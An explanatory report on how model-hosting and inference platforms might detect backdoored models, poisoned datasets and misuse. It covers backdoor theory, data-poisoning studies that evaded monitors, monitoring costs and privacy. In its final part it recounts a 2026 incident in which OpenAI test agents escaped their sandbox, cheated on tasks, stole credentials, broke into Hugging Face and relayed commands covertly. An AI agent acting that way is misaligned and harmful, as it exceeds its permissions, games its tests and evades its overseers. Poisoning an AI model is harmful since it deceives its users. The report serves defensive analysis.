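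Their other result holds even against someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data but replaces the initial random numbers with specially chosen ones that look random. Telling these from truly random numbers would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible because it is tied to hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The proof covers models trained with "random Fourier features", a much simpler technique than those behind language models. A similar proof, based on a different assumption, covers networks with a single hidden layer.

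If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a detector that works for every kind of model. It does not show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable, and practical detectors can still catch attackers who use cruder methods. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data (adding examples chosen to produce the bad behaviour) would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

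Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on backdoors planted only through the labels of training examples, which indicate when the model should misbehave. The model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule with the same error rate. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor will not work. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this pattern.

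This is of limited help to a platform, because when a model arrives, the platform has no labelled examples of the trigger and may not know that there is one. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Someone who trains and uploads their own model can also write a backdoor directly into the weights, which the proof does not cover.

### Screening the training data

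Hugging Face also hosts datasets, and a poisoned one can affect every model trained on it. A platform could screen datasets for harmful content, since text is easier to read than weights. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that such screening would miss a lot.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against it. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. In *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, Voss (2026) reports that the data got past the monitor because it judged each row separately, and that models trained on the data sought more autonomy.

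For a platform, the biggest concern is that uploaders can practice getting past its checks. If Hugging Face published its verdicts on datasets, as it does with malware scans, an uploader could revise a poisoned dataset until it passed. The platform could make this harder by limiting how often an account can resubmit or by keeping some checks private. But even private checks may have trouble with data that looks harmless. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested filters on two datasets that taught a model the same false fact in different ways. One dataset made the model more misaligned than the other, but the filter results did not show which. Standard tests could still detect the misalignment after training, because it appeared in many kinds of conversation.

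*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes a case where testing the trained model can also fail. The researchers told a language model always to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

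Their explanation is that the poisoned data always combines two things, the number task and the name Michael. The model can attribute the German influence to either, and training favours the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without that influence, so the model attributes it to the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that the model picks up:

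L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)).

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula predicts 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% after 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added.

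The effect also occurred with misbehaviour, though more weakly. Clarke and colleagues used examples of an assistant cheating on its tasks when told to care only about passing the grading script. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under the same instruction but stayed at 4.5% under a normal one.

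A platform that screens datasets one at a time could therefore approve a poisoned dataset and a clean one that become harmful only when a user combines them. It could train a small model on each dataset, test both models and find nothing wrong. Training on a mixture of the suspect dataset and similar clean data would be a better test, but the platform would have to guess which clean data to use. In the German experiment, general instruction data did not work at all. So far the evidence comes from small models and poison the researchers made themselves, and nobody has shown that an attacker has used the effect.

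A platform also can't assume that a poisoned dataset will contain a large amount of poison. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that a small, constant number of examples could plant a backdoor regardless of the dataset's size. The attack in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* depended instead on the percentage of the dataset that was poisoned. The choice of examples also matters. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5% of the harmful data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size produced only 20%.

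### What testing every upload would cost

Hugging Face had 2.96 million models at the end of July 2026 and 3.27 million public repositories on November 26. If both figures count the same thing, it gains about 2,650 models a day, or 970,000 a year. Suppose that testing one takes an hour on a rented graphics processor at $3 an hour. This has to cover loading the model, a few hundred test prompts and a trigger search like Microsoft's. An hour is probably generous for small models and far too little for the largest, which need a whole server. Suppose also that the tests wrongly flag 1% of models, and that a specialist spends four hours on each flag at $100 an hour. The average cost per upload is then

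$3 + 1% × $400 = $7,

or about $6.8 million a year in total. More than half of that is for people to look into false alarms. The false positive rate is also the least certain number here. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a result from so few models is compatible with a rate of up to about 21%. At that rate the yearly cost would be about $83 million. On the other hand, a scanner that recovers a working trigger makes the reviewer's job much quicker than four hours, because the reviewer can type in the trigger and see what happens.

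A platform could save money by testing fewer models. It might test a model only once it reaches 200 lifetime downloads, which about 14% of the models on Hugging Face have done. Or it could test only the most capable models, but in much more depth. The last row of the table is based on testing 50 such models a year at $100,000 each, most of which would pay for several weeks of expert work.

| Which models the platform tests | Models a year | Cost per model | Cost a year |
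|---|---|---|---|
| Every new upload | 970,000 | $7 | $6.8 million |
| Those that reach 200 downloads | 140,000 | $7 | $1.0 million |
| The most capable, in depth | 50 | $100,000 | $5.0 million |

The 200-download rule takes few resources, but it leaves the first 200 downloads of every model unprotected. Testing only the most capable models makes more sense for a model like GLM-5.3, whose danger comes from its capabilities, and the platform could finish testing before publishing the weights. But that approach would not catch a backdoor in a small, popular model.

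A platform could combine the approaches by testing capability once for each family of models and running only the refusal test on the copies, since a quantized or lightly fine-tuned copy usually has about the same abilities as its original. The refusal test requires 200 short answers from each model, which would take minutes for most models. The platform would have to repeat it whenever the weights changed. Otherwise, an uploader could pass the test with a harmless model and replace it afterwards, much as Mir2k did with its chat templates.

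## What can a platform that runs models see in their use?

A backdoored model that passes every test at upload does no harm until someone triggers it. If it is running on an inference platform when that happens, the platform operator's computers handle both the triggering request and the response. A repository's operator cannot see how a model is used after it is downloaded.

An inference platform also knows which account sent each request, when, and from what internet address, and usually who pays. It learns the most from agents. A language model cannot run a command by itself, so it writes the command as a "tool call". The customer's software runs it and sends the result back to the model with the next request. The platform therefore sees what the agent tried and what happened, except for anything the customer's software does without calling the model.

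Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrates how much investigators can learn about an operation. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a campaign that the company links to Russian espionage. The group behind the campaign used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and found that the group had stolen the software kit for a drone's vision system.

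### What platforms say they keep

A platform can process a request without storing it. The table summarises the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and the router OpenRouter. It also includes *Zero Retention*, the policy of abliteration.ai, which runs a model with its safeguards removed for its customers.

| Service | Prompts and outputs | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, by default | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Results from safety classifiers, account and usage data |
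| OpenAI's API with zero data retention | Not kept, except images that may show child sexual abuse | Account and usage data |
| Anthropic's API with zero data retention | Not kept, except to obey the law or combat misuse | Results from safety classifiers |
| OpenRouter | Not kept unless the customer opts in, with exceptions | Length and response time of each request |
| abliteration.ai | Not kept by default | Length and time of each request, error codes, billing data |

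OpenAI and Anthropic offer "zero data retention" to approved business customers. abliteration.ai gives it to everyone by default, even though people seek out that service because its model does not refuse requests. If one of its customers used the model to plan an attack, the records the company says it keeps would show how much text the customer had sent and when, but not what the text was about.

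OpenRouter's customers can partly choose how closely they are watched. OpenRouter checks all traffic for child sexual abuse material, even for customers who have asked for zero retention, and may keep what it finds. Some of the providers it connects to have a "Safety Retention" policy, under which OpenRouter or the provider may keep any request to prevent abuse, but a customer can exclude those providers with a privacy setting. Customers can also restrict a single request to providers with a particular data policy, so someone could send ordinary work anywhere and suspicious work only to providers that store nothing.

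Both routers and hosts can cut customers off. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* allow it to suspend, revoke or limit an account's access. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, may close an account without notice for prohibited use, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms. But a company that stores no prompts can use this power only if it catches the misuse as it happens or hears about it from someone else.

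### From a suspicious request to a closed account

The most detailed public accounts of monitoring come from companies that run their own models. These companies usually start with a classifier that scores each request or answer for signs of misuse. Google runs classifiers automatically on its cloud service and may log a customer's prompts for investigation if a classifier detects something suspicious. A classifier can also block an answer before it reaches the customer.

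This works on someone who asks outright for ransomware, but less well on misuse split into harmless-looking pieces. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could come from a defender, but together they might suggest an attack. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one gets through. Many such attempts from one account are much stronger evidence of misuse than any single attempt.

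The same goes for an agent that misbehaves without its user wanting it to. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. Its next command might be ordinary, such as copying a file, so a monitor must connect that command with the earlier instruction to recognise the problem.

Sometimes even a whole conversation does not reveal misuse. Anthropic found that the operators of a group of dating apps had used Claude to play about three-quarters of the people whom users could meet, sending roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operators' instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed that users were paying to talk to people who did not exist. The accounts stood out because most reached Claude through Chinese resellers that use networks of false accounts.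 Anthropic often detects these networks by looking for account fraud, whatever the conversations are about.

The next step is therefore to look for links between accounts. Anthropic attributes its largest such case to Alibaba, a competitor, which it accuses of collecting Claude's answers to train Qwen models. At its peak, the operation sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, which a busy coding agent might also produce. But the requests contained the same instruction, and many accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that seemed to come from private homes. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool.

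If the automatic systems flag something serious, a person may review it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* explains that human experts review material only after a classifier has flagged it. The platform can then slow, suspend or ban the account, and it can inform other organizations. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. In the dating case, Anthropic gave details to Apple, Google and the companies whose models had been used for other parts of the work.

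It is hard to know how much this process misses. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it chose accounts it had enough detail to assess, and it could not count attackers it never noticed. The process can also be too slow. An attacker Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group used a stolen API key, the password a customer's software uses, for about three weeks. One of the group's breaches took only hours from first access to bulk data theft.

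### A hundred thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a large platform handles 100 million harmless requests a day, and its classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of them. That still gives

100,000,000 × 0.1% = 100,000 wrong flags a day.

If each false alarm took a reviewer ten minutes, the platform would need more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days just to clear them.

Counting flags by account reduces the work. Suppose the requests come from a million accounts that send 100 each, and reviewers look only at accounts with at least three flags in a day. If the wrong flags were spread at random, the chance that a harmless account would reach three is

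1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) ≈ 1 − 0.90479 − 0.09057 − 0.00449 ≈ 0.00015,

where P(*k*) is the chance of exactly *k* flags. That is about 150 accounts a day.

In reality, false alarms are concentrated among people whose legitimate work looks like misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts how commercial models refused to analyse evidence of an attack on Hugging Face for the company's own investigators. Suppose 1,000 of the million accounts belong to security teams, and the classifier flags 5% of their requests. About 880 of these accounts would reach three flags on a given day. Reviewers would then have roughly 1,000 accounts to examine, which would take about 60 people at half an hour per account. The burden should fall further with time, since the same security teams would be flagged every day and a reviewer could approve them once.

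However, a fixed threshold would be unfair to heavy users. An agent that sends 10,000 harmless requests a day would be wrongly flagged about ten times, so the platform has to compare the number of flags with the number of requests. An attacker can also stay below any threshold by using more accounts. Someone with 5,000 accounts could send 10,000 flagged requests a day without any account exceeding two.

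Linking the accounts would expose this. If 5,000 unrelated, harmless accounts each made 100 requests a day, together they should produce about 500 false flags a day. If 5,000 accounts that shared a reseller or a payment pattern produced 10,000 instead, the platform would have strong evidence of misuse, even though no single account looked unusual. The platform has to find the right group to make this comparison, so attackers spend money on making their accounts look unrelated.

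### When the work is spread over several platforms

An operator can link accounts only on its own platform. In the dating scheme, Claude wrote the conversations, a small model from another company suggested replies to the apps' human workers, and a third model produced images. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a probably Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. A company that saw only those prompts would not see the finished videos.

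An agent could routinely divide its work this way. It might ask one model to explain a piece of software, another to find a flaw in it, and a third to write an email that gets an employee to open a file. Each platform would see a request that thousands of honest customers also make. If the agent used a router, it would need only one account, and only the company running the router could see all three requests.

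Some services also hide the customer from the platform. The search company DuckDuckGo offers a chat service that removes users' internet addresses before passing their messages to OpenAI or Anthropic, so the messages all seem to come from DuckDuckGo. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) examined another kind of tool, open-source programs that pool the free allowances of many accounts without permission and offer them as a single service. The researchers notified the operators of 64 affected services and advised them to watch for coordinated use across accounts.

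To see an operation that spans several platforms, their operators would have to share signals. They already do this case by case, after an investigation. A system that worked while an attack was still going on would need much more:

- a way to recognise the same customer on different platforms, such as a payment card, a device or a distinctive instruction that keeps recurring;
- records that each company keeps long enough for the others to compare;
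- a common format, and rules on what a company may do when it receives a warning;
- a legal basis for giving competitors information about customers.

Companies could exchange scrambled versions of email addresses instead of the addresses themselves, but anyone with a list of addresses can scramble them in the same way and look for matches. Sharing would also spread mistakes, so a security firm that one platform wrongly flagged could lose access to all of them on the same day. A service that stores no prompts and advertises a model without refusals has little reason to join such an exchange.

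### Checking who the customer is

Banks must find out who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". A similar duty could apply to the companies that rent out the computers on which AI runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest case for this. It argues that training and running the most advanced models takes so much computing power that developers must either own large data centres or rent space in someone else's. The companies that own the data centres, which it calls compute providers, could therefore act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. The paper gives them four jobs: keeping models secure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules.

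Much of this monitoring does not require reading anything private. Compute providers already have billing details and technical data on how customers use their chips. According to Heim and colleagues, that is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one at scale, and roughly how much computing it uses. But without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot check which data went into training or block one particular model.

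An inference platform does not have this difficulty, because it chose and loaded the model. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition, though they note that the same four jobs could apply there. The two kinds of company could complement each other, because someone who avoids inference platforms by downloading an open-weight model may still need to rent a server for it, and the firm renting it out would at least have the customer's name and payment record.

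The proposal as written would rarely apply to that person. It targets customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and Heim and colleagues suggest exempting smaller ones. Running one capable open-weight model takes a single server. The US policy they used as their example, Executive Order 14110, directed compute providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

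Later authors disagree about how well the argument for intermediaries carries over from training models to using them. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that it "transfers cleanly to inference", but also cites work arguing that capable open-weight models run in too many places for a few large cloud companies to control. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether a cloud company could spot misuse from computing patterns alone, for example when someone uses a great deal of computing to search code for security flaws. This might work if such heavy use were unusual, which is doubtful now that legitimate agents run for hours.

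Identity checks would make false accounts harder to create. Anthropic counted 5,380 of them in the network that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used to reach Claude, and that many convincing passports would be much harder to obtain than that many email addresses. The checks would not stop people from using stolen keys, because those keys belong to real customers who would have passed. Verified identities may be most useful when an agent misbehaves by accident, because its owner has no reason to hide and the platform would know whom to contact.

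### The privacy objection

People tell AI models about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and companies use them on source code, contracts and unannounced products. Monitoring means a third party processes all of this to find a few offenders. Storing it creates another collection that hackers can steal and employees can misuse. *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring how people use a model intrudes on them far more than monitoring how a company trained it.

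Many businesses also have a legal objection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists rules that limit who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or financial information that is not yet public. A law firm cannot satisfy such a rule by trusting the AI company's reviewers to be careful. It may also have to tell its clients about each new company that stores their data.

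Anthropic's threat report shows how revealing the records can be. It found that Moonshot had been passing some customers' requests to Claude while telling them they were using its own model, Kimi. From those requests, Anthropic could tell that one user, probably connected to the Chinese military, was studying footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Detecting that user may be welcome, but the requests also exposed working passwords from several large Chinese companies, sent by an engineer who seems to have been doing an ordinary job. Neither user could have known that Anthropic would receive their data.

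Governments and courts can demand whatever a platform keeps. Anthropic publishes reports on government requests for data every six months. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*. A platform can therefore keep a promise to delete data after 30 days only if no court orders it to preserve the data. A government looking for dissidents could use the same records, and the same classifiers with different instructions.

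Strict monitoring could also make misuse harder to detect if it drives people to platforms that keep no records or to models on their own machines. Some attackers would leave, as would some doctors and lawyers who handle confidential data, and the platforms that monitor would see less of both groups' activity.

Customers pushed back when Anthropic tightened its data retention rules in 2026. From June 9, the company required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even from businesses that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that nobody at the company can read the conversations by default. Only a few approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Axios reports that the company expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.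 In September, Anthropic restored zero retention for eligible customers while it prepared a different system. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes the change as a response to pressure from businesses.

### Monitoring with less exposure

The simplest way to protect privacy is to keep less data. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests storing logs only when a highly accurate detector finds a particular kind of misuse. The platform would then store no logs for nearly all customers, but it would miss attacks split into harmless-looking pieces, because it would have deleted the first piece by the time the second arrived. Keeping only the classifiers' results, as Anthropic does under zero retention, is a better compromise. Those results would be enough to apply the three-flag rule above, but a reviewer looking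 at an account with 12 flags and no text could not tell a security team from an attacker without asking the customer.

Another approach is to study conversations in bulk. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that uses a language model to summarise each conversation, for example by what the user asked for, and to leave out personal details. The system then groups similar summaries, describes each group, and discards groups with too few conversations or users. Another model grades each description from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. An analyst can learn, without reading any conversations, that many people are using Claude to write fake reviews.

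These layers can fail together, as Clio's developers acknowledge, and a description that identifies no individual may still reveal something sensitive about a small community. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from Clio's output. The minimum group size also limits what such a system can detect. With a minimum of 50 conversations, the example *CLIOPATRA* gives, the dating scheme would show up clearly, but a lone attacker with 20 conversations would not appear. Clio is good at finding kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to look for, but the platform has to go back to individual records to stop a particular account.

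OpenAI and Anthropic have both turned to a design in which prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls, and the AI company's software searches them for patterns over time. OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. When the software detects a problem, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it is, and uses that to decide whether to act. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, sends the alert to the customer, whose staff investigate.

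Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank with a stolen key or a misbehaving agent, since the bank wants to know and can act at once. It would be useless if the customer were the attacker, so its value depends heavily on which customers are allowed in. Under its data policy, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if that is necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can also have people read the content its classifiers flag. Neither company's system covers consumers, and a small host of open-weight models would have to build its own.

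Confidential computing goes further, because the processor keeps a customer's data in a sealed area of the machine that even the operator cannot read. Before sending anything, the customer's device checks a cryptographic proof of which software is running inside, a step called attestation. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains how the company uses this to offer AI features in WhatsApp, whose messages it has promised not to read. An inference platform that worked this way could not hand over its customers' conversations to a court or search them for misuse.

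A platform could put the classifier inside the sealed area and let out only a warning. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such designs, argues that they can strengthen safety and privacy together. Tetali acknowledges that software updates, incidents and appeals remain difficult. Attackers constantly change their methods, so the classifier has to change too, and customers must check again that each new version does only what the platform promises. When the classifier makes a mistake, nobody at the platform can look at the conversation to find out why. Under Private Safety Processing, a customer who wants to appeal can choose to show OpenAI the relevant records, but these may be the ones the customer adopted the system to keep private.

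## What happened when misbehaving AI agents used and attacked hosting platforms?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the agents on its own computers, so it was in the best position to see what they were doing. But Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and three days after shutting the agents out, it still did not know whose they were.

### From a test to an attack

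In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. To measure everything its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests from customers. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet. The agent could get software only through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran internally.

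According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They also used it as a message board, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. On July 8, an agent that was stuck on its task left a request for help there, and others found it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that used the board by the end of July 13, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three researchers attribute about 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

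Most of these agents had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into using the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and some inferred that Hugging Face might store material about the test.

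On July 10, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in the software Hugging Face uses to process them. The agents first obtained production passwords and later ran their own commands on the servers. Less than 13 hours after gaining control of part of one server, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of computers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and modified code in a private repository, but the change never reached the software that Hugging Face runs.

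Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day: 3,779 on Thursday, July 9, 1,135 on Friday, 7,677 on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday, July 13. The table lists the main events alongside what each company noticed.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
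| May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory | A team at OpenAI, around that time |
| June 26–27 | Took control of Artifactory and scanned OpenAI's network | OpenAI's monitoring tool; staff let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI, which rebuilt it |
| July 8–10 | Reached the internet again and collected Hugging Face credentials | Neither company reports an alert |
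| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut off access on July 13 |
| July 19 | Took control of a research cluster at OpenAI | OpenAI's monitoring tool |

### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the important signals from its security systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this triage system with discovering the attack by connecting several signals.

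However, the system did not alert the on-call staff quickly enough. Waizel (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident*, explains that each signal could have had an innocent cause. The system combined the signals into a recognisable attack but rated its severity too low to trigger a fast alert. The agents broke in on a Saturday and stayed for about two and a half days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

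Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the attack for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, adds in an article for the training institute SANS that the agents' early probes were individually too weak to justify escalation. An inference platform has the same difficulty when an attack is split into harmless-looking requests. Hugging Face had largely solved the problem of connecting the signals, which usually gets the most attention, but it lost time deciding which alerts were urgent enough to contact staff on a weekend.

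About 28% of the recovered actions took place on the Thursday and Friday, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday. Hugging Face had less chance to notice this early activity because much of it was on a computer outside the company. The agents had taken over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public, and they used it as a base. Hugging Face learned what they did there only when it recovered some of their logs while stopping the attack.

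The credentials gave Hugging Face a better chance to stop the agent. Hugging Face hosted the public dataset that exposed them, so it could have searched for them and revoked them before anyone used them. A simple search might have failed, because according to OpenAI's summary the agent "reconstructed" the 14 credentials, which suggests that they did not appear in the dataset in their usual form. Hugging Face could also have watched for accounts that suddenly connected from unfamiliar computers. Waizel recommends this check, which does not depend on knowing how a credential leaked. But it would raise false alarms whenever a user changed machines or rented a new server, which must happen constantly on a site with 18 million users.

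### Public datasets as a relay

Once inside, the agents used Hugging Face's public features to control the machines they had taken over. They put commands in a public dataset, which a program on each compromised machine checked every five seconds. The program carried out any new commands and uploaded the results, which the agents then read like any other visitor to the site. One agent also used a public dataset to copy out a private archive, which it encrypted, split into five parts and uploaded.

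This helped the agents because the machines' normal job was to read datasets, so a connection to Hugging Face would not have looked suspicious the way a connection to an unknown server might have. Scanning the uploads for malicious code would have helped little, since an encrypted archive looks like random data.

The timing of the requests was more revealing. A program that checks a file every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day, and OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 machines. If each machine had run the program for a full day, together they would have made about 700,000 requests, all at a regular interval and mostly for the same small file. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for Hugging Face's own processing machines to make that many requests, although a busy dataset can receive as many from the public.

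By using public repositories, the agents also left evidence that others could find. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 files the agents left there. An attacker who rented a private server would have left much less for outsiders to study.

Agents had used Hugging Face as a tool before the July attack. On May 26, during unrelated research at OpenAI, agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens (a kind of password that programs use), created a repository and set up a small web application to relay their internet traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence that the two incidents were connected. In both, the agents did things that Hugging Face lets any user do, such as creating repositories, uploading files and running small applications. Hugging Face could hardly prohibit those activities, so it would have to recognise abuse from the pattern of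 use or from the stolen accounts.

Blocking the relay would not have isolated the agents, because they also moved data through an account at another storage company, which OpenAI does not name, and through public text-sharing services. Hugging Face could see only the traffic that crossed its own site.

### How the attack ended

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. It closed the flaws they had used, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Lee writes that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because scattered pieces of test code looked just like software that attackers install to keep hidden control of a computer. Rebuilding was safer than trying to work out which pieces were harmless.

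The attack was already weakening by then. Recovered actions fell from about 320 an hour on Saturday to 162 on Sunday, then to about 79 on Monday before the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by Sunday morning, including those of every agent they had identified as a main coordinator. They do not know why so many ended at once. The agents had also found little at Hugging Face that helped them cheat. The July attack is therefore weaker evidence about containment than it first appears, because Hugging Face shut the agents out only after most of the attackers had stopped.

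Losing access to Hugging Face also didn't stop the agents that were still running. From July 13 to 19, they turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. Only OpenAI could shut them down, and it began stopping the tests on July 19, after its own monitoring tool raised an alert. By July 23 it had locked away the weights of the research model and its close relatives, apart from one version that it found and shut down on July 29.

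Hugging Face hosted neither model, so the most it could do about the agents themselves was to find out who ran them.

### A week to find the source

That took seven days from when Hugging Face cut off access. In its July 16 disclosure, the company said it did not know which model had powered the attack, or even whether the model was commercial or open-weight. Its evidence pointed mostly to innocent people, because the agents had logged in with the credentials of real Hugging Face users and their commands came from an application that belonged to a Modal customer.

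OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI received the alert about unusual activity on its research network, which seemed unrelated at first. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with the unnamed storage company. On July 20, they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

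Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

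Each company had held part of the evidence for days. They could probably have made the connection sooner if they had been able to compare stolen credentials and suspicious accounts automatically, as inference platforms might one day do with signs of misuse. On July 17 they were already in contact and Hugging Face had a list of the credentials it had replaced, but OpenAI did not yet know that it had anything to compare.

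OpenAI could have known much earlier, because in late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After Artifactory failed on July 4, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. The cybersecurity tests restarted on July 7, and agents had a new board within about a day.

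Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. Similarly, at Hugging Face, a monitoring system worked, but the people who could have acted on its findings did not get complete information in time.

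The delay also deprived Hugging Face of a warning. OpenAI's agents had used exposed Hugging Face tokens on May 13 and May 26. If OpenAI had investigated thoroughly then, it could have told Hugging Face more than six weeks before the attack that its agents were collecting and using other people's credentials.

### Commercial models refused to analyse the attack

After stopping the attack, Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had done. It had records of more than 17,000 events, and some of the agents' commands were encrypted. The records were also confusing, and Lee describes them as full of the agents' monologues and pieces of test code. Hugging Face therefore wanted AI models to do most of the reading.

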